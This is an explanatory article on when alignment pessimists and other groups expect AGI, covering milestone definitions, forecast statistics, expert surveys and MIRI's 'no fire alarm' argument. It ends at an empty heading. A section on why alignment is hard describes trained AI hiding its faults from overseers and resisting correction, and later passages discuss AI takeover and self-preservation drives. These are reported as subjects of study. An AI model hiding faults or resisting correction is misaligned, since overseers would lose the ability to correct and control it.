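# AGI timelines among alignment pessimists: is it expected before the 2030s?

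## What the forecasts are about and who the pessimists are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and AGI timelines are forecasts of when it will arrive. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment pessimists think catastrophe is highly probable if AGI is built with present or foreseeable methods. Some of them expect AGI before 2030, some expect it in the 2030s, others think it will take decades, and a few decline to name a year.

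Whether pessimists expect AGI before the 2030s depends on the pessimist, which event they are dating, and what it means to "expect" it. Newcomers tend to underestimate how much the last two matter.

### The milestones

AGI is a poor target for a forecast because people mean different things by it. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room for argument over whether AGI already exists. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recounts that, around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra and many others who work on AI risk disagreed.

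The wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at any task without help, and 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation. A machine that could beat people at any task could presumably also do every job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the word AGI for this reason and forecasts dates for narrower milestones.

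The earliest relevant milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be contributing at that point, but the AIs matter more. Writing code is only part of AI research. A person or an AI still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill that forecasters call research taste.

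Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies a similar test to wider fields in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). A field reaches "parity", a notion Greenblatt takes from Cotra, when firing all the humans in it would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gave even odds of parity in AI research and development by early 2031, and of parity in everything needed to keep AI running and to win wars, including mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing, by late 2034. Cotra's dates for roughly the same two milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. One forecaster can therefore give two dates almost four years apart without contradiction, and an interviewer who asks only "when is AGI?" may get either.

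Another common milestone is AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. The milestone is met once this is feasible, even if employers haven't adopted the technology. Many of those roles involve physical work, so the date depends partly on progress in robotics.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The definition does not include robotics. This is what the AI Futures Project means by "AGI" on its charts. To pass the project's test, a system placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all of them at once.

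Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe ASI more loosely, as a system "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

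Unlike these levels of capability, AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It might never happen, even if AI reached every one of those levels. Takeover also need not mean extinction, because AIs that still depended on human workers to run power plants and chip factories would have a reason to keep some people alive. Cotra argues in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* that the full extinction of humanity by AI seems to require a self-sufficient AI, one that can maintain and expand its own hardware with no humans left. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that milestone within ten years, but calls it a fairly late one.

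Forecasts for the same date can differ widely depending on the milestone. In January, Cotra (2026) gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026, 5% to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control, in which AIs operate outside any human authority and even the US military could not regain control of them. Within about a month, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts published alongside these already felt much too conservative.

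### A date is shorthand for a distribution

Strictly, a timeline is one person's probability distribution over the date of a milestone. It gives, for every year, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. Common summary figures are the mode, which is the most likely year, and the median, which is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%.

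For AGI these figures usually lie far apart because the distributions are lopsided. Progress could stall for decades, but AGI can't arrive before today. In a typical forecast from December 2025, since revised towards earlier dates, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. With such a long tail, the most likely single year is normally well before the median.

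Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. When their group, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model that December, several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for doomsday. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared an old mode with a new figure computed from median assumptions. Part of the apparent delay therefore came from the change of statistic.

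Two people with the same median can also disagree a good deal. Ada and Ben, for example, are two invented forecasters writing at the end of 2026.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2030 | 10% | 35% |
| Lower quartile | early 2031 | early 2029 |
| Median | mid-2033 | mid-2033 |
| Upper quartile | start of 2036 | start of 2045 |

If "expect" means "think more likely than not", neither Ada nor Ben expects AGI before the 2030s. But Ben gives it more than one chance in three, which is ample reason to act as though it might happen. If each forecaster's probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, Ben puts nearly 12% on each of the years 2027, 2028 and 2029, but only about 4% a year on 2030 to mid-2033. Ben's most likely years are therefore all before 2030, even though Ben's median is later, while Ada's most likely years are in 2030 or after.

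The two would also update differently if AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2030. Ada would remove a tenth of the distribution and rescale the rest, which would move the median to around the start of 2034. Ben would remove 35%, which would move the median to about 2041. Ben's original median of 2033 was a sort of average of two beliefs, that present methods might produce AGI very soon and that the wait could be long if they don't, rather than a prediction about 2033 itself.

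Subtracting one median from another can also mislead when the distributions are skewed. Suppose progress has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for finishing the first stage is one year from now. There is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year, so the median for finishing the second is eleven years from now. The medians are ten years apart, even though the second stage will more likely than not take one year once it begins. Greenblatt makes the same point with real forecasts. His medians for AI research parity and Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if AI research parity comes before 2035, the median wait between the two is only about 1.75 years.

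The phrase "by 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last, whereas "before the 2030s" means by 31 December 2029. A forecast of just "2030" is also ambiguous. When the AI Futures Project charted its members' past statements, it treated a bare year as the middle of that year, which puts a median of "2030" just outside the present decade. A difference of a year matters here because many of the medians are close to the end of 2029.

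Forecasters also differ in their political assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Greenblatt's forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive attempts to slow AI down. Someone who thinks an aggressive slowdown attempt is likely could accept either set of dates as a technical estimate and still expect AGI later.

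The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that most people should hold neither a short timeline nor a long one. Ord reasons that while well-informed experts still disagree, no one knows enough to justify a narrow range of years. Ord's own 80% range, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, runs from 3 years to 100. Placing someone with a range like that in the "before 2030" or the "decades away" camp would leave out most of what they believe, so "short" and "long" are best read as describing where most of a person's probability lies.

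### Why pessimists think alignment is hard

The case for pessimism starts from how developers make today's AI systems. A large language model is a neural network made up of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict text and then by reinforcement, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. They choose the training material and the scoring, but they do not write the model's goals and cannot yet reliably read them off the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare training to evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced but produced humans who crave ice cream. A system that behaves well throughout training may likewise have picked up an aim its developers did not intend, which happened to produce good behaviour there.

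With weak systems, developers can notice the mistake and retrain. The second part of the argument is that this stops working once a system is stronger than its overseers, because it might hide the fault or resist correction, and the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Earlier successes would also be weak evidence of safety. Kraus reports the argument that any AI people can safely test is necessarily operating under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so relying on the tests is like trusting a spacecraft to work near Mars because it worked on Earth.

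Kraus is not persuaded that this makes disaster nearly certain. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can halt the process, look at the results and change course. The argument also assumes a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems too strong to correct. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation of AI might help align the next. Kraus points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect such a break, and much of the disagreement over how dangerous AGI would be depends on whether there is one.

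### Conditional risk and p(doom)

An alignment pessimist is someone who puts the conditional risk high, meaning the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives at a stated time. There is no agreed threshold for "high". The better-known figure, "p(doom)", is a person's overall probability of catastrophe, so it also depends on whether and when AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance this century, and catastrophe an 80% chance if it arrives, has a p(doom) of 16%. Someone who is sure that AGI is coming and gives catastrophe a 16% chance has the same p(doom), but only the first person is clearly an alignment pessimist.

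Yudkowsky has made both conditional and overall predictions. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That is an overall probability, so it also implies that people will build such an AI within Roose's lifetime.

When AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be if it does are separate questions, and people hold every combination of views on them. In the 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence is probably only a few years away and that none of the default paths through it are safe. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and he is broadly optimistic about what it will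 bring. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AGI may well take decades but will be gravely dangerous whenever it comes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects slow change and sees AI as a "normal technology" that societies can manage. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), he argues that the need to test AI in the outside world limits how fast it can develop.

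Yudkowsky and Soares fit only half of this scheme. They put the conditional risk about as high as it can be, but on timing they commit only to the view that superintelligence will be developed "at some point".

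## What surveys of AI safety researchers report

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year, but many others in their field have named one in surveys. The most direct evidence is a February 2026 poll of people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers say they checked its claims by hand.

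### The summit's dates

The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They asked for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median answer was 2030.

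Most of these respondents therefore did not expect AGI before the 2030s, if "expect" means "think more likely than not". Only 22% of them, 13 people, gave it even odds or better by 2030. Respondents gave only a year, so the 13 include anyone who wrote "2030", and fewer may have expected AGI by the end of 2029. But at least half of those who answered the optional question gave AGI at least a 25% chance by 2030, and 73% of the whole group gave it even odds or better by 2035.

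The definition made these dates somewhat later. Several respondents pointed out that many 2025 jobs, such as construction, cutting hair and waiting tables, require physical work, and said they expected robotics to be the limiting factor. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. If every respondent's date had been three years earlier, the median would have been 2030, and between a quarter and half of the group would have expected AGI before the 2030s. The wording of the definition therefore matters a great deal to whether respondents expect AGI before the 2030s, even though it shifts their dates by only a few years.

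The narrow spread of answers can also make respondents seem more confident than they are. The range from 2031 to 2036 describes how much their medians differ, and each respondent may be far less sure than that. They could nearly all give a median of 2033 while each thought 2028 and 2060 quite plausible. In January 2026, for example, Kokotajlo's own 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. One reader of the results cited that range as evidence that the survey understated the uncertainty, and another replied that one person's distribution is different from a crowd's medians.

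### The summit's risk estimates

The organisers also asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nobody answered below 5% or above 95%. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more.

These figures are not quite estimates of the chance of AI takeover, because the question did not mention AI and one respondent had nuclear war partly in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans would have on reflection still had a major influence on it. A third asked how much control most people have over their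 own lives even today. Someone who answered 25% and someone who answered 50% may therefore expect much the same future and differ only in how they define disempowerment.

The figures are also overall probabilities rather than conditional ones. This probably matters less, because respondents who think AGI is more likely than not by the mid-2030s will mostly be close to certain of it by 2100, so the two probabilities will be similar. A typical attendee, then, thinks AI could quite possibly end in catastrophe but probably won't. The nine who gave 70% or more are much closer to the usual picture of an alignment pessimist, but the organisers did not publish a separate median date for them.

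The organisers published a correlation of −0.25 between the 59 respondents' AGI dates and their risk estimates, so people who expected AGI later tended to see less risk. They called the relationship weak and noisy, and calculations that they did not include, based on their figures, support that description. Squaring the coefficient gives 0.0625, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong link to none at all. The interval also assumes a roughly random sample, which this was not.

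The effect is small when measured in years. The middle half of the dates spans five years, which suggests a standard deviation of around four. A correlation of −0.25 then means that a respondent whose risk estimate was 24 points higher than another's gave, on average, a date about one year earlier. Knowing that a summit attendee was very worried would tell you little about when they expected AGI. The result does not show that pessimists in general expect AGI soon, or that expecting AGI early causes pessimism. Supporting the causal claim would take arguments about mechanism, not just a correlation.

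People's AGI dates were more clearly connected with their views on resources. The organisers asked whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, the main worry of alignment pessimists, averaged −0.14. People who dated AGI to 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for it, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it.

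People with later dates for AGI do not necessarily think misalignment is a minor danger. A vote to give it fewer resources may just mean that it already gets a large share. One commenter argued that respondents had probably read the question in different ways. Some may have wanted resources for every problem to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. One respondent said that all the problems deserved much more support and that the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

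### Who was in the room

The main objection in the comments on the results was that the organisers had polled people who already agreed with one another. One commenter wrote that invitations favoured a cluster of views associated with effective altruism and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and also suspected that the reading list had influenced their answers. Widely read memos by prominent people had urged more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, and the attendees then asked for the same.

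One of the organisers accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk but thought the second was overstated. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start, but attendees' votes soon determined the ranking. Many attendees had also probably filled in the survey before reading the memos or the full agenda, though the organiser did not have full data on this. The objection applies mainly to the questions about resources, because a memo about authoritarian states would not obviously change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

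Another commenter listed five groups that the description of the main cluster did not fit: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning, people who study how many AIs and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented, without saying which. The commenter had expected this but cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI, and guessed that the summit would do only moderately well on that measure. If MIRI and the pause campaigners were among those missing, the published risk figures are probably too low for the field as a whole. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports an earlier poll of 44 people, which went directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently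 left OpenAI. A commenter on those results noted that the MIRI estimates were much higher than the rest. The effect of these groups' absence on timeline estimates is less clear, since MIRI's leaders are reluctant to give dates.

The blogger titotal argued that surveys of AI safety leaders produce early dates partly because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join the field, while those who think it is very far away are unlikely to become leaders. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI but doubt that AGI is close tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The agreement of 59 people on the 2030s is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their timelines had not influenced their choice of field, though the dates could still be right.

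The same selection process could distort the correlation between dates and risk. If people join the field because AGI seems either near or extremely dangerous, those who expect it late will mostly be people who find it extremely dangerous, since anyone who thinks it distant and fairly safe would not have joined. This would link later dates to higher risk among the people who joined. The survey found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, −0.25, so the correlation among AI experts at large could well be stronger, but a sample of people who joined the field can't be used to measure its true size.

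### Other groups and other questions

Two much larger surveys asked people outside the safety field. In autumn 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors polled 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. This is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the organisation that hosted it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

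| Group | Asked in | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can beat people at any task without help | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
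| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2047 |

The AI researchers' answers are the oldest, and they were already changing quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the survey's date for the milestone moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in the 2023 edition, a shift of 13 years in about one. The aggregate dates also depend partly on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and pool the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls.

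The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered only about three months after the summit, so the age of the data can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the definition is easier in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, which several summit respondents gave as their reason for later dates. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to who answered.

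Two features of the panel's question make its "2050" easy to misread. The date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median of 2050 applies only if they do. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and a rough interpolation puts even odds in the late 2050s. The experts' 25% date of 2039 likewise becomes a chance of about 20%. (Medians from different people don't combine exactly, so these are approximations.)

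The question was also about what panelists will agree on, and they may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it does. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it should answer 2045. The institute had earlier misreported the answers to a similar question. It said experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, but the panelists had forecast how their fellow panelists would describe the progress. After readers including titotal pointed this out, the institute revised its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

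The groups differ more on risk than on dates. About half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, the lowest answer anyone gave at the summit, and their mean was 16.2%. Grace and colleagues nevertheless found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Concern about catastrophe is therefore common among AI researchers, though very high estimates are uncommon.

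*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much selection can affect estimates. It reports answers to a question adapted from the same survey, given by people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, higher than that of the summit's professionals. Two years of AI progress and changes to the question may explain some of the difference, but audiences at public talks are unlikely to know more than researchers do.

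Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the causes of such gaps. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field did not ask when AGI would arrive, but two of the statements were closely related to that question.

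| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

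The safety researchers were more inclined to think that AGI is close enough to matter and that present methods can reach it. The groups were surprisingly close on whether advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves, but differed far more on whether people could switch such an AI off. Field sorts the answers into two outlooks, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent.

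Most of this is weak evidence about safety researchers, who made up only 9% of the sample and came mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Each of their nine average scores is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The comparison between academics and industry includes more people, but the response rate was only 10%, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

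Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such concepts clearly should come first. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the correlation could arise even if the reading changed no one's mind.

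Some people outside AI safety also expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (unrelated to Field's 111). IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. These respondents have not chosen careers that depend on AGI being near, though they presumably read many of the same forecasts as AI safety researchers.

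### How group forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored until it arrives, but forecasters do have track records on nearer milestones, and most expected those milestones to come later than they did.

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a site that pools its members' predictions. In 2021 the community expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that they were underreacting. But there were only two moves, and ChatGPT, which arrived in late 2022, could account for much of the shift.

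A 2022 forecasting tournament gives a cleaner test because it asked about an event with a clear outcome. Its 89 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so this miss could be bad luck, especially since people who think forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress have reason to pick out the worst misses.

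Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd underestimated progress too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

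Some expert forecasts proved too low within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey conducted from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a difficult programming benchmark in 2026. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

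The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave about 2054 as the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2025, the panel expected this sooner. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or lower (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to Todd, who had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

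Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also overlooked that when benchmark scores rise steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores looked further from high ones than they were.

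Such large surprises changed forecasters' views less than might have been expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale with the rise of humanity at the top. Among experts who had also replied the previous summer, the average answer rose by only 0.2 points, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average moved by 0.39 points.

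Forecasts of AGI should not necessarily all move earlier by the same amount, because most of the misses concern benchmarks and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answers. Todd points out that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The summit's definition, which covers over 90% of roles, falls between mathematical ability and economic impact because it requires abilities well beyond mathematics but does not require employers to use them.

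The best-known aggressive scenario, AI 2027, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to around 75%. Progress has so far been faster than the expert panels predicted but slower than AI 2027 did, and the summit's median of 2033 also falls between those forecasts.

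That median is now ten months old. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had all come to expect fully automated AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that finding concerns policy and gives no date. Nobody appears to have asked safety researchers the summit's question about dates again.

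## The view that the outcome is predictable and the date is not

Yudkowsky, Soares and their organisation, MIRI, think nobody knows enough to name a year, although most people in these surveys were willing to. They are nearly certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. But they can only guess when someone will build it, and they doubt that anyone can do much better until it is too late to matter.

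### Easy calls and hard calls

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. They consider the danger of superintelligence an easy call and the date of its arrival a hard one. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and in 1939 wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard was right about what was coming, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

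Their other example is the Wright brothers. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. (MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* gives the figure as fifty, while Yudkowsky and Soares give it as a thousand.) About two months before the Wrights flew in 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

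Both technologies came sooner than experts expected, so on their own they would be a biased sample. MIRI also mentions technologies that took longer than expected. Fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years, and self-driving cars took surprisingly long because engineers struggled to remove rare failures. Together, the cases suggest that an expert's sense of whether a technology is near or far off is poor evidence of when it will arrive.

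Historical examples like Szilard's give less support to the "easy" half of the claim, that the outcome is predictable. By 1939 physicists had split uranium and could measure the neutrons that came out, so Szilard's warning rested on experiments. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on superintelligence, and the prediction that it would kill everyone rests on the arguments about training and correction that Kraus disputes. Some people with similar fears make a weaker claim. *lukeprog's quick takes*, written by an Open Philanthropy employee, contrasts Yudkowsky's "everyone dies" with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's version, in which everyone *probably* dies if someone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions.

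Someone can consistently be sure of an outcome and unsure of its date if every likely route leads to that outcome. But MIRI is also unsure of the route. Yudkowsky's best guess is that developers need between zero and two more innovations as significant as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. If two are needed, the first superintelligence will come from methods that nobody can yet describe. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of the outcome therefore assumes that these methods will leave developers as ignorant of their systems' goals as present methods do. That is plausible, but it is a further prediction about technology.

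*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize, replies to the book with a different complaint, that its stories of doom can't be falsified. Because the prediction has no deadline, it can't be refuted by a date passing. It would be refuted if someone built a superintelligence and everyone lived, but Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build one.

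### Why they expect no clear warning

MIRI expects little warning partly because abilities may appear abruptly. Chimpanzee and human brains are broadly similar, yet only humans build rockets, apparently because our ancestors crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not. MIRI expects AI to have thresholds too, including the point at which AIs improve AI research enough for each gain to speed up the next. A steady trend is little help in estimating how far off such a threshold is. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's measured performance improves with more computing power and data, but they do not specify what score amounts to superintelligence.

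The other reason concerns how people react to signs of danger. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

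Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of being wrong about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that there will be many signs that AGI is coming, all of them open to argument, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

He argues that the date of an invention depends on the best-informed team in the world, while most opinions about it come from people who know much less. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In the last few months before it, Fermi knew it would work, but a physicist outside the project would have noticed no change. He also argues that experts judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels with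 present tools, though in machine learning a task that strains the whole field may take a student a week five years later.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months it was about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but Yudkowsky argued that people who struggle to say what AI can't do within two years should not be confident about the next ten. The same argument counts against confidence that AGI will arrive within two years.

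Events since 2017 mostly fit the essay, with one exception. Yudkowsky listed signs that sceptical scientists said would convince them AGI was near, including an AI that seemed smart in conversation, which he treated as equivalent to AGI already existing. ChatGPT later seemed smart to many of its users without being AGI. People argued about what this meant instead of agreeing that AGI was near, as the essay would predict.

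The essay also made a stronger claim, that there would never be a time before AGI when people could call for action without fear of looking foolish. That claim has held up less well. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They may still disagree about the date, but a researcher who worries in public is no longer seen as a crank.

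### Cotra's attempt to calculate a date

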